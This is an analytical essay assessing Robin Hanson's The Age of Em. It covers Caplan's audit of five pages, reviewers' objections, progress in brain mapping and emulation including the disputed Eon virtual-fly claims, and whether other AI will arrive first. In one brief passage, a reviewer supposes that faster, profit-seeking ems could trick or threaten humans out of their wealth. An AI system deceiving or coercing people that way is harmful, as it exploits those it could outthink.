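Most of the "long-term" forecasts behind Tetlock's main results covered only three to five years. He and his colleagues published more evidence on longer forecasts in 2023, but even the 25-year questions each concerned a single outcome, such as whether a particular country would deploy a nuclear weapon.

Nobody has a track record of predicting when ems will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem for human-level AI, which can also arrive only once, so nobody can have a record of predicting it correctly. People who do well on precise, short-term questions may also do badly on vague, long-term ones. This makes it hard to judge any estimate of p, including the one in three that Hanson's figures suggest. It matters less for u, because his claims about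 em society don't depend on the date.

Hanson's best reason for not taking the historical record too literally is that he assumes the technology, while someone who predicts life in a hundred years has to guess which technologies will arrive as well as what people will do with them. But Hanson still has to predict what people will do with the technology, and Wise's finding suggests that this is harder than predicting which technologies will arrive.

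### A whole society, graded early

The book that Hines graded may be the closest comparison to The Age of Em, since it also describes a whole society. Hines, Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie published it in 1997, after a three-year project for 18 large organisations, and it describes the United States and the world in 2025. They listed 83 assumptions about 2025 that they considered highly probable and 24 that they considered slightly less probable. The assumptions covered health, the environment, population, international tensions and public values as well as technology.

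Hines rated all 107 in 2009, with 16 years still to go, and he was sometimes generous. The team had predicted that people in advanced nations would each use only 66 percent as much energy as in 1990. He rated this "on track" while admitting that it wouldn't happen if present trends continued. He also rated factory-made housing as on track to be the norm in advanced nations by 2025, but it wasn't. The team did better with its forecast that computers would translate text well enough for many practical purposes.

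Hines judged the forecasts about food more harshly. The team had expected people in advanced countries to eat much less animal protein, but by 2009 this change was happening more slowly than predicted. He blamed social resistance, and noted that the team had already studied two decades of forecasts in which food changed more slowly than technology allowed. Hanson would reply that competition among ems would overcome such resistance. It might, but the example suggests that forecasters can know social resistance slows change and still underestimate it.

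A new panel could grade all 107 properly, which would tell us more about forecasting whole societies than another study of individual inventions. But Coates and his colleagues were predicting what would happen, whereas Hanson describes what would follow from one assumption. Researchers could test his method more closely by collecting old writing that assumed a technology and described its consequences, such as 1970s essays on what offices would be like if every worker had a computer. Judges would score only the essays whose assumption came true. They would also score simple guesses that office life would stay the same, because an essay could have got a lot right just by saying that workers would still have meetings, bosses and lunch breaks.

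## How did reviewers score and judge the book?

Nobody can yet check forecasts about ems against events, but a critic can check whether they follow from Hanson's assumptions. In 2016 Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason and his most persistent critic, did this for five random pages and concluded that Hanson was about 80 percent wrong. Hanson went through Caplan's comments and put his own error rate at 63 percent, or 31 percent without their dispute over docile ems.

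### What Hanson asked critics to score

Before the test, Hanson's *My Questions For Bryan* distinguished two ways to judge each of his "hundreds of specific forecasts". A critic could say whether he believed the forecast, all things considered, or he could accept the premises and say whether the forecast agreed with what simple, widely accepted academic theories imply. Hanson wanted the second because he claimed expertise only in applying such theories from many fields to one scenario.

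He also thought that finding a few mistakes would prove little, since anyone could find some among hundreds of forecasts. So he asked Caplan to imagine giving the same task to a large random sample of tenured social scientists, and to say where Hanson would rank among them for accuracy and for number of forecasts. He needed both rankings because a professor could score well on accuracy by making only ten safe forecasts.

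Caplan (2016) put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for quantity. But Caplan never fully accepted the standard, because he thought it couldn't be used to predict who would be emulated. If owners copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, he wrote, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong".

That reason doesn't fit well with the low ranking. If standard theory can't settle who gets copied, the other professors would have had the same problem, and most would presumably also have assumed that fairly ordinary people would be copied, which would put Hanson near the middle. Caplan could answer that many professors would have noticed the problem, but he gives no reason to think four in five would have.

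Hanson couldn't see why most of his details would depend on docility. For example, cheap copying would push wages down whether or not ems were docile, and firms would still train a few ems and copy them many times. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

### Five pages and 23 verdicts

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan limited himself to three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organization and sociology. He used a random number generator to choose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, then quoted 23 passages from them and commented on each. The passages covered subjects from innovation and city size to em identity and the fate of humans.

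Caplan agreed outright that copying whole teams would let productive firms displace others quickly, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He rejected several passages because he expects ems to be docile. For instance, Hanson thinks ems from large clans would feel like expatriates among other clans, while Caplan thinks they would identify with their owners and have little personality. Caplan called three passages "Very vague, but ok" and said he would need a lot of background reading just to understand another, about how copied teams would share parks.

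Caplan admitted that he didn't know quite how to score all this, and he didn't explain his 80 percent figure. He clearly accepted only four of the 23 passages. Counting the other 19 as wrong gives 83 percent, so he may have done something like that.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four passages aside. Caplan couldn't judge one, and in another he disputed only the word "participate". Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two. Caplan clearly misread one of them: Hanson wrote that taxes can't discourage retired humans from working, and Caplan answered that humans would tax ems. The other case is less clear. Hanson had written that if most ems lived in a few giant cities, "nations and cities would merge", and Caplan understandably took this as a forecast of national mergers.

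Hanson counted seven of the remaining 19 verdicts as agreement and 12 as disagreement, which makes him 63 percent wrong by Caplan's judgment. Six of the 12 disagreements depend on whether ems would be docile. Hanson wrote that without that issue, Caplan would score him as only 31 percent wrong. But he got this figure by dividing the other six disagreements by all 19 verdicts, which counts the six docility forecasts as correct. Excluding them from the total as well gives six out of 13, or 46 percent.

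| How to count Caplan's comments | Wrong | Counted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear agreement counts as right | 19 | 23 | 83% |
| Hanson's recount, with four passages set aside | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| The same, but six docility disputes count as correct | 6 | 19 | 32% (Hanson gives 31%) |
| The same, but without those six | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Without those six or the three "very vague" verdicts | 6 | 10 | 60% |

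The last row matters because Hanson counted "Very vague, but ok" as agreement. One of those passages says that larger cities "could allow great increases in social complexity". That claim is hard to get wrong, so Caplan's "ok" is no evidence that Hanson worked out anything difficult.

Two of the other agreements are also weaker than they look. Caplan accepted that the em economy would grow "much faster" than ours, but he meant only a few extra percentage points a year. He called the passage on humans living like retirees "basically right", but only if ems are robot-like. On Hanson's own premises, Caplan expected the friendly relationship between humans and ems to end within a year or two. Hanson had asked critics to accept his premises, so by his own standard that prediction should probably count against him.

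The comments are better evidence of how much of the book depends on docility, the question that prompted the test. Caplan criticized at most nine of the 23 passages (39 percent) by arguing that ems would be docile or enslaved. That is a large share for one disputed premise, but far below 90 percent.

### The disagreements that don't depend on docility

Four of the 12 disagreements would remain even if ems were as independent as people today, and they fall into three groups.

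Hanson had written that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease. Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems as much as germs trouble us. Hanson replied that he had mentioned earlier in the book operating systems whose cores are mathematically proven secure, and designs that limit what each part of a system can do. But such a proof covers only the software, and a thief could still trick or bribe an em who had legitimate access. Hanson expects most ems to fear the theft of their minds, so he can't think the problem is completely solved.

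Hanson inferred from past evidence that most gains from innovation would come from many small improvements in practice. Caplan asked why this pattern wouldn't reverse if the innovators were all copies of a few people. Hanson replied that he had "no idea" what Caplan was thinking. Caplan may have meant that a million copies of one engineer would all have the same small ideas. They might, but small improvements often come from working with a particular machine or customer, and the copies would work with different ones.

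Caplan's other two points concern cities. He pointed out that telecommuting hasn't done much to change city sizes, and thought that virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons to live near each other. Hanson answered that virtual reality would be a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only over short distances because of signal delays. He added that perhaps 20 percent of ems do physical tasks, and that all ems need hardware that somebody has to maintain.

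Baum also questioned the forecast that ems would cluster in cities, and a commenter on Hanson's blog mentioned an economist on Amazon who complained that the book never shows what ems gain from clustering. In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson said he was surprised that Baum had any doubts. He has taught urban economics, and thought it "quite safe" to predict clustering when congestion falls and most of the forces that favour clustering remain strong. But copying weakens one of those forces. Firms gather in cities partly to draw on a large pool of workers, and an em firm could order a copy of the worker it wanted from anywhere. Shared cooling and quick meetings would still favour cities, though it isn't obvious how large they would have to be.

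### What a fairer check would need

Even if the 19 verdicts were a random sample of independent claims, the 95 percent confidence interval around 63 percent would run from about 41 to 81 percent. The verdicts aren't independent, because claims on the same page tend to share a subject. All six docility disputes come from pages 241 and 304, which are about clans and identity. On the other three pages, Caplan disagreed with six of 11 passages. If the random draw had picked two pages on city traffic instead of those two, docility might hardly have come up.

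Scoring the book with a margin of error of about ten percentage points would require around 100 independent claims, and more if they came in clusters. The pages should come from all six parts of the book. Caplan left out the part on physics, so he may have missed some of Hanson's safest claims.

Someone other than the judge should also list the claims before scoring starts. Hanson counted about 35 claims on the five pages, more than Caplan did, either because Caplan skipped some or because some quotations contain more than one. Claims too vague to be wrong should go in a separate category. Several judges who haven't already published a verdict on the book should then score the rest, each in their own field.

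The judges would also have to apply the standard Hanson proposed. Caplan cited no research in his comments and mostly said what he himself expected. So the 63 percent figure measures how often one economist disagrees with Hanson, not how often Hanson departs from standard theory. Hanson complained about this, and asked Caplan for citations and other economists for their opinions.

To learn how Hanson ranks against other social scientists, someone would need to give them the book's assumptions and have them write their own forecasts. If economists and sociologists who had never read the book independently predicted low wages and giant cities, that would be good evidence that those forecasts follow from standard theory. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since Hanson's point is partly that few academics try to combine so many fields.

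Such a check could help to test a claim Hanson makes in the preface to the 2018 paperback, which he posted on Overcoming Bias. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis will be "mostly right on what happens then". This is half the overall minimum he gave in the hardback, but that figure was for the analysis being useful, which is easier than being mostly right. If ems have a one in three chance of coming first, the analysis needs only a 15 percent chance of being mostly right in that case. Hanson could still defend the 5 percent figure if he lost the argument over the five pages.

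### Too sure, or not sure enough?

The other reviewers gave no scores, but several commented on how confident Hanson seemed. Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, found Hanson's confidence in his "brilliantly weird extrapolations" both impressive and peculiar. He objected that nobody can study the future, and that Hanson's appeal to "common sense" should make readers wary. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that the purpose of theory is to help us infer things where we have no data. He also noted that Poole hinted at many errors without naming any. Poole had also asked where the sources were, though the book has 31 pages of references.

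Musgrave is more sympathetic. He compares theorising about the future to playing tennis without a net, and points out that nobody now alive will be able to falsify Hanson's predictions. He also calls the book speculative because Hanson thinks he can quantify his subjective beliefs. But he argues that although everyone's evidence comes from the past, almost all of us will live in the future, so social scientists should put far more effort into studying it than they do now.

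Clegg, who gave the book three stars, considered futurology so unreliable that he called the book "theory of science fiction". In *Age of Em Criticism*, a round-up of early reviews, Hanson reports that Peter McCluskey thought him borderline overconfident overall. The physicist Richard Jones had nearly the opposite complaint, that Hanson is often unable to make a firm prediction. Jones found this admirably even-handed but thought it weakened the case that social science can predict much about ems.

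Both complaints can be fair, because Hanson might be too sure that standard theories apply to ems and still find that those theories point in different directions. In discussing war, for example, he finds some tendencies that make it more likely and others that make it less likely.

Baum thinks that some of the extrapolations are strained, that Hanson misuses some of the literature, and that he could have been more careful in connecting studies of people to claims about ems. He doesn't explicitly accuse Hanson of overconfidence, and he calls the book a "significant accomplishment" and a baseline for later work. Ronald Bailey mostly summarises the scenario in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, his piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, and writes as if the technology will arrive this century.

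### Could anyone build an em?

Jones objects mainly to emulation itself. Engineers design computers so that software doesn't depend on the details of the physics underneath, which means an emulator only has to reproduce the logic. Jones argues that evolution put no pressure on the brain to develop a similar separation. Emulating a brain might therefore require a model, accurate down to the molecules, of how it develops and changes, and he doesn't expect one any time soon.

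Hanson replied that brain scientists do see familiar design principles in the brain, and that he trusts them over a physicist's general scepticism. That is reasonable, but he gave no evidence on how much molecular detail matters. If Jones were right, that would not refute most of Hanson's forecasts, because they are conditional on ems existing and being cheap. But a model with molecular detail would need far more computing, so early ems might cost too much to compete with human workers.

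Clegg similarly suspects that scanning every neuron, with its connections, chemistry and electrical state, will take longer than the century Hanson allows.

The sociologist Steve Fuller reviewed the book for the Journal of Posthuman Studies, and Hanson quoted the review on his blog before it came out. Fuller thought that computers able to do everything a brain does would use a prohibitive amount of energy, and that ems might consume more than humans ever had. A commenter on Caplan's post guessed that an em would need five to ten times as much power as a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's energy, so such an em would use about as much as one or two whole people.

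Hanson replied that, by his estimate, an em would use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed. He also doubted that energy would limit the em economy during the year or two it lasts. His first point addresses the energy use of a single em, but Fuller was also worried about total use. At 20 watts for each multiple of human speed, a trillion kilo-ems would use about 1,000 times as much energy as the world does now. Even if hardware became 100 times more efficient than a brain, they would use ten times as much.

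The second answer looks doubtful too. If energy use starts at today's level and doubles every month with the economy, it exceeds all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 13 months. Ems could delay this by starting from a small base or by quickly reducing the energy used per unit of output. But energy is still a plausible limit on growth within Hanson's timetable.

### Would today's theories apply?

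Several early reviewers doubted that anyone could forecast a society so different from ours. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, asked whether a hunter-gatherer or a farmer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson answered in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* that today's sciences explain past farming and foraging societies in some detail, so they apply beyond our era.

It is easier to explain a society after learning how it turned out, though. A better test would be to give social scientists the technology, climate and population of a past society they knew nothing about, and ask them to predict its customs. Hanson's method would look much stronger if they did well, although they would be predicting people with bodies and children, which ems don't have.

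Jones also asked how anyone knows what foragers valued, since few forager societies lasted into recorded history and our knowledge of them comes from anthropologists with their own biases. Hanson summarised this as not trusting anthropologists to describe people they've met. But Jones made the narrower point that the evidence is thin, which mainly affects Hanson's forecasts about em values.

Caplan objected to the forecast that poverty would make ems conservative, because income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had cited studies of how culture varies with the wealth of nations. If Caplan meant individuals in one country, both could be right, since rich and poor Americans might hold similar views even though rich and poor countries don't. The comparison between countries seems more relevant to em society, where nearly everyone would be poor.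 Poole thought Hanson simply assumes a return to pre-industrial norms. Hanson said he argues at some length for such a return, but only in attitudes and the institutions that depend on them, perhaps including democracy.

In the Financial Times, Sarah O'Connor found some of the forecasts old-fashioned, such as male ems preferring females who look young and fertile. Hanson pointed to the research he had cited. That research is about people who can have children, but ems reproduce by copying, so his forecast depends on ems keeping the preference when it no longer helps them reproduce. They probably would for a while, because an accurate copy of a brain would include its tastes.

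Poole's more basic objection was that he would take an offer to upload his mind and then destroy his body as a threat of murder. The first ems would have human minds and might feel the same about ending copies, in which case many of the stranger customs Hanson predicts would never develop. Hanson replied that not everyone has to share Poole's feelings. A few volunteers out of billions could fill the em world, and if there were only a few, "they'd each earn trillions".

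Selection does answer much of Poole's objection, but the trillions cause a problem for Hanson's forecast that wages will fall to near subsistence. Wages fall that far only if clans compete, and a handful of volunteers could agree to keep them high. Presumably such fortunes would soon attract more volunteers, but until then the em economy would look more like a cartel than the competitive market Hanson describes.

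Bailey also doubted Hanson's comparison between deleting a recent copy and erasing a piece of software, responding "Really?" He thought that fully aware copies who didn't want to end could be a huge source of conflict, though he conceded that they would have little computing time to plan a rebellion. Hanson doesn't mention this objection in his round-up, where he says that Bailey hardly evaluated the book.

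### Would ems leave humans anything?

Baum thought Hanson was too optimistic about how humans who own part of the em economy would fare. He argued that if ems are so much smarter and want profit, they could surely trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth. Hanson replied that smarter people have never taken everything from the rest. He said that wealth correlates only weakly with intelligence, and that retirees keep great wealth although they are less powerful than younger people in most ways.

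This is good evidence about gaps between people, but the gap between a human and a kilo-em is much larger. A swindler who thought 1,000 times faster than his victim would have nearly three years to prepare for tomorrow's conversation. Humans would need fast ems to protect them, and the law would have to keep those ems honest.

Fuller compared how ems would probably see humans to how we see other primates. He said that as ems developed, they might find human needs so hard to relate to that they neglected us. He suggested that Hanson consider a "zoopolis", a legal order that formally includes other species. Hanson said he had imagined something closer to retirement, with ems and humans sharing the same courts and banks.

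Hanson also thought that ems would identify with humans more than humans identify with ems. He wrote that only about half of people who imagine stepping into a Star Trek transporter see the person who comes out as themselves, while nearly everyone who imagines coming out sees the person who went in as themselves. He cited no survey, but the claim fits with ems being copies of people who grew up as humans. Ems would remember that life, whereas no human remembers being a chimpanzee. Fuller could reply that emigrants lose touch with their old country even though they remember it.

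On one of the pages that Caplan checked, Hanson writes that humans without assets, charity or government support are likely to starve, and Caplan agreed. Hanson adds, however, that when hardly any humans work, governments can move money between humans without discouraging work. Governments could also afford this support, so whether anyone starved would depend mostly on politics. If supporting every human without assets took 10 percent of human wealth at the start, and that wealth then doubled every month, the same support would take less than 0.2 percent six months later.

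### Would the em world be good?

Hanson says that the book neutrally reviews many ways of evaluating the em world, and that he tried not to take much of a position. But Baum quotes a proposal near the end of the book to "subsidize the development of related technologies" so that the em era arrives sooner and more smoothly. Baum considers this position "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous", given what might happen to humans. In his reply, Hanson quoted the passage but didn't defend the subsidies. He said that readers always look for such a position in a book like his and then complain that he hasn't defended it enough.

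Poole called the em world hellish and "quite horrific for everyone involved". Hanson answered that he didn't mind people disliking that world if they understood it, but that their dislike seemed to spread to his analysis. That may be true of Poole, but it doesn't fit the other critics very well. Caplan thinks his own version of the em world would be a great outcome, yet he rejects most of Hanson's details. Scott Alexander sees Hanson's world as full of happy and complex creatures but gives it a low moral value, and he still highly recommended the book.

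Much of this dispute depends on whether ems matter as people do. Bailey ended his review by saying it depends on whether you think of ems as "our posterity or as alien replacements". Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he judges their world almost entirely by what it does for humans. Someone who thinks ems would be conscious has to care about trillions of lives and decide how to add them up.

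A trillion kilo-ems would live a thousand trillion subjective years in one calendar year. The roughly 100 billion people born so far have lived about 3 trillion years, at 30 years each. One year of the em era could therefore outweigh all of human history if the total amount of worthwhile life is what matters, provided that a typical em's life is worth living. The number of ems adds nothing if we care instead about how well the average person lives, and long working days at near-subsistence pay then count for much more.

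Pay is a poor guide to how an em would feel, however, because Hanson's ems never go hungry or fall ill, and they live in comfortable virtual surroundings. In his Econlib review, Caplan accused Hanson of trying to calm readers with bad arguments, such as that nearly every animal that ever lived got by on subsistence. Caplan said no parent would find that comforting. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that it wasn't his job to make readers like the age of em, only to keep important considerations in their minds.

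That is a good defence of a forecast but not of the subsidies. People who want to bring the em era forward need some reason to think the result will be good, including whatever follows that year or two. Hanson told both Baum and Fuller that humans should worry most about what follows, and he says nobody knows what it will be.

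## Are emulations likely to come before other human-level AI, and what holds if they do not?

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving well before any other software that could take over human work, because he derives their jobs and customs from an economy in which nothing else can do their work. If other software takes over first, it matters much less whether the em world would be good.

### Two centuries, or four, or less than one

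Hanson estimated when ordinary AI would arrive by informally asking experienced researchers how far their own field had come in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, gives Hanson's figure as "at least 400 years", which matches only the 5 percent answer. Emulation seemed possible to Hanson within about a century, so he expected ems to come first.

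It makes some sense to ask researchers about the twenty years of progress they have seen rather than the next fifty years. But to estimate what share of the distance they have covered, they have to guess how much is left, so their answers still depend on a forecast.

Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under 50 years, yet accepted much weaker evidence about emulation. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when scanning and simulation would be ready, and relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists. The objection seems right. Because Hanson estimated the two dates in such different ways, the gap between them may reflect his methods more than the technologies.

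Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as the economy grew and tools improved. Hanson had answered that extra research funding usually produces much less than proportionate progress, citing Alston and colleagues (2011). Alexander found that the cited study was about government-funded farm research and crop productivity. He added that private research funding usually has a much larger effect than public funding.

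Diminishing returns, which Hanson may well be right about, are not enough to justify his estimate. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every 15 years and the pace of progress grows only with the square root of that number, a rule Hanson has suggested. The pace then doubles every 30 years. A field that covered 5 percent of the distance in its first twenty years would need about 90 more years to finish, instead of the 380 it would need at a constant pace. One that covered 10 percent would need about 63, instead of 180. Both fall within the century that Hanson allows for ems, so his prediction that ems will come first depends on AI research hardly speeding up.

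### Planes without feathers

Alexander's more general argument against ems coming first was that engineers have usually built machines before anyone understood the biology that does the same job. They made cars by working out the physics of combustion, not by imitating muscle proteins. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their plane didn't flap its wings. Even copying biology closely is hard, and Alexander pointed to the poor record of attempts to simulate worms and a small part of a rat's brain.

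Hanson can reply that these machines each do one fairly simple thing. An engine has to produce force, but it doesn't have to heal or grow. If human-level intelligence is a large collection of different abilities, as Hanson thinks, building it from scratch could take much longer than copying a brain that already has them all. But this assumes that engineers have to build each ability separately. The companies behind today's language models mostly train one large network on an enormous amount of human writing, and it picks up many abilities without anyone designing each one or scanning a brain. Hanson's two options, hand-built software and copied brains, seemed to cover the possibilities better in 2016 than they do now.

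### Where the brain maps have got to

The three technologies that emulation needs, brain scans, cell models and cheap computers, have all improved, but at very different rates.

The scans have improved a lot. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain connectome (a map of neurons and their connections) so far. It covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Researchers sliced the tissue, photographed it with electron microscopes and traced the neurons using AI and human checking, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At that rate, a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take about 23 million years of labour.

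But that rate is falling quickly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

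| Animal | Best wiring map, by 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worm (302 neurons) | About ten complete nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | Complete brain and nerve cord |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with tracing and checking under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked |

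Current mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the fly researchers' next targets are young zebrafish and adult Danionella, a small fish, with mice and humans further off.

Computers are probably the smallest obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory. A single top-end processor can do the arithmetic fast enough, but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. If each human neuron needed as much memory as a mouse neuron, emulating a human brain would take about 4,500 to 9,000 such processors. At $1 an hour per processor, for example, an em would cost at least $4,500 for each hour it experienced. Prices would have to fall a hundredfold before an em could undercut a worker paid $45 an hour. Computing has become cheaper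 by more than that before, and Hanson allowed a century.

### A map doesn't show what the cells do

The cell models are much further behind. Microscope images show which neurons connect, but very little about the molecules inside them, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell.

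Researchers could fill these gaps by recording a living brain and fitting a model to the recordings. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best simultaneous recordings cover roughly 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. Recordings also tend to be too slow to catch individual signals. They expect physical constraints to severely limit recordings of whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future, but see no such fundamental limit on mapping dead tissue. They plan to learn in small animals how to infer what a cell does from its structure and molecules, then apply this to larger brains. Nobody can do that yet, which supports Hanson's 2008 guess that cell models would come last.

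Simple models can still do surprisingly well. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the female fly's brain using neurons that all had the same properties and fired when their summed inputs reached a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of contacts on the map by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

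This is good evidence that wiring matters, but flies are an easy case. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex. Employers would want an em for what the original person had learned, such as knowledge of the law. A model that got the general human wiring right but lost the details would lack that knowledge.

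### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a combination of existing parts: Shiu's brain model, another group's model of fly vision and a third group's simulated body. The program passes information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of neurons in the brain model control direction and speed, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, turns their signals into leg movements. Eon's researchers chose by hand how strongly the neurons affect the body. The visual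 system runs but has little effect on behaviour, and the model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

So the fly in the video walks partly because somebody trained its legs to walk. The account only sharpened the objections of neuroscientists who were already sceptical. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

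In September, after the male fly map came out, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from the senses to movement. One fly's creator admitted that it had trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. "We have not uploaded flies", Mineault wrote. The new map should help with part of the problem because it includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. The nerve cord matters a great deal in flies. A Harvard and Princeton team that published its own map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in June found that local circuits often control behaviour without a single command centre in the brain (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*).

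Part of the dispute is over what "emulation" means. Zanichelli and colleagues use the word only for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, and call a model that merely matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Under Hanson's standard, which requires close to the same outputs for the same inputs, either kind of model would qualify as long as it kept working in untested situations, which ems would face every day.

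A better test for Hanson's purposes would be to teach a fly to avoid a particular smell, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map avoided the smell too. If it did, and a model of an untrained fly didn't, researchers would have shown that they could copy a memory, which they would need to do to make any em.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon would have to guess most of the wiring unless someone maps a whole mouse brain far sooner than current projects expect.

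### Which now looks closer?

In 2016 Alexander contrasted programs that beat chess grandmasters with a simulated worm that barely wriggled. Worm models now reproduce some basic behaviours. Over the same period, language models have gone from producing garbled paragraphs to writing working software and drafting contracts, though people still have to supervise most long projects.

Expert surveys are a less reliable guide than Alexander's objection suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. But when the researchers were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date moved to 2116, a century after Hanson's book. The two questions ought to have similar answers, so Hanson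 had some reason to distrust surveys. Even so, ems have no clear lead if the later date is right, and would be far behind if the earlier one is.

Other AI also has the advantage of more people working on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, less than a fifth of the number who answered that one survey.

Ems therefore seem unlikely to come first. They still could, mainly if progress in other AI stalled for decades while brain mapping kept getting cheaper. AI might also speed up emulation, as it already has by tracing neurons, but software good enough to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience could probably do most other jobs too.

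Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, in a talk in Puerto Rico with the same title as the book. He also advises Eon, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Another adviser, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, complained publicly that he had told the company not to claim an uploaded fly without very good evidence, and Hanson reposted the complaint. These actions suggest that Hanson still takes emulation seriously and doesn't think it has arrived, but they don't show how likely he thinks it is to come before other human-level AI. His 2018 preface gives a related estimate, a chance of at least 5 percent that something like ems comes first and that his analysis is mostly right. Because that figure requires both to be true, Hanson could hold that view while thinking it quite likely that ems won't come first.

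### What needs only labour that people can copy

Caplan complains on Econlib that Hanson's whole analysis assumes fully human ems. This is too strong, because the forecasts about wages and growth depend only on cheap, copyable labour in a competitive market.

Recent economic models reach similar conclusions without mentioning brains. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and workers' share of income approaches zero. Hanson's ems also earn roughly what their hardware costs, but an em can live on this wage, while a human might not be able to. The wage is low only if computing is cheap. If $2,000 of computing replaces a bookkeeper for a year, an employer has no reason to pay a human bookkeeper much more than that. If computing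 is so scarce that the same work costs $60,000, the bookkeeper can still earn a good salary.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as a set of tasks, with machines taking over progressively harder ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. They can rise as long as people still do tasks that machines can't, because more machines make those tasks more valuable. Wages collapse if machines eventually do every task, but they may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain.

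Ems would skip most of that process. A working copy of a lawyer can do every part of her job that doesn't require a body, including the parts nobody knows how to describe, so no harder mental tasks are left for her. Other AI could leave people such tasks for years, and their wages might then rise before they fell. Ems would replace workers fairly suddenly once hardware was cheap enough.

The argument for fast growth applies in much the same way to other human-level AI, since factories could make hardware for any kind of software worker. Hanson's 2001 growth model was about machine intelligence in general.

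### What needs a human mind

Other claims in the book lose some or all of their support if the workers aren't copied from people:

| Claim | What it requires | If other AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls towards the cost of computing | Copyable labour and competition | Still follows |
| The economy grows much faster | Copyable labour and factories that make it | Still follows, at an uncertain rate |
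| Humans live on investments or support | The same, plus secure property | Income follows, security is less certain |
| Workers cluster in a few dense cities | Fast workers who often need quick replies from each other | Depends on how the software works together |
| Most workers are near a peak age | Minds that learn, then become inflexible | Follows only for software that ages in this way |
| Tasks last about an hour between breaks | Brains that tire | Loses its basis |
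| Clans share money and legal liability | Trust between copies of one person | Loses its basis |
| Workers fall in love and practise religion | Human desires and habits | Loses its basis |
| Old workers retire to slow speeds | A wish to go on existing | Loses its basis |

A claim that loses its basis may still be true. The owners of some other kind of AI might, for example, make all copies of one program share legal liability to simplify lawsuits. But Hanson's evidence about families and twins wouldn't help predict that decision, because the owners would have their own reasons for it.

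Software trained on human writing resembles ems in some ways but not others. It may greet people at the start of a meeting because people do so in its training data, and Hanson expects ems to keep that custom too. Fatigue is different, because a program can write convincingly about being tired after a long day without getting any worse at its job. So Hanson's predictions about manners might apply to such software better than those about needs such as rest.

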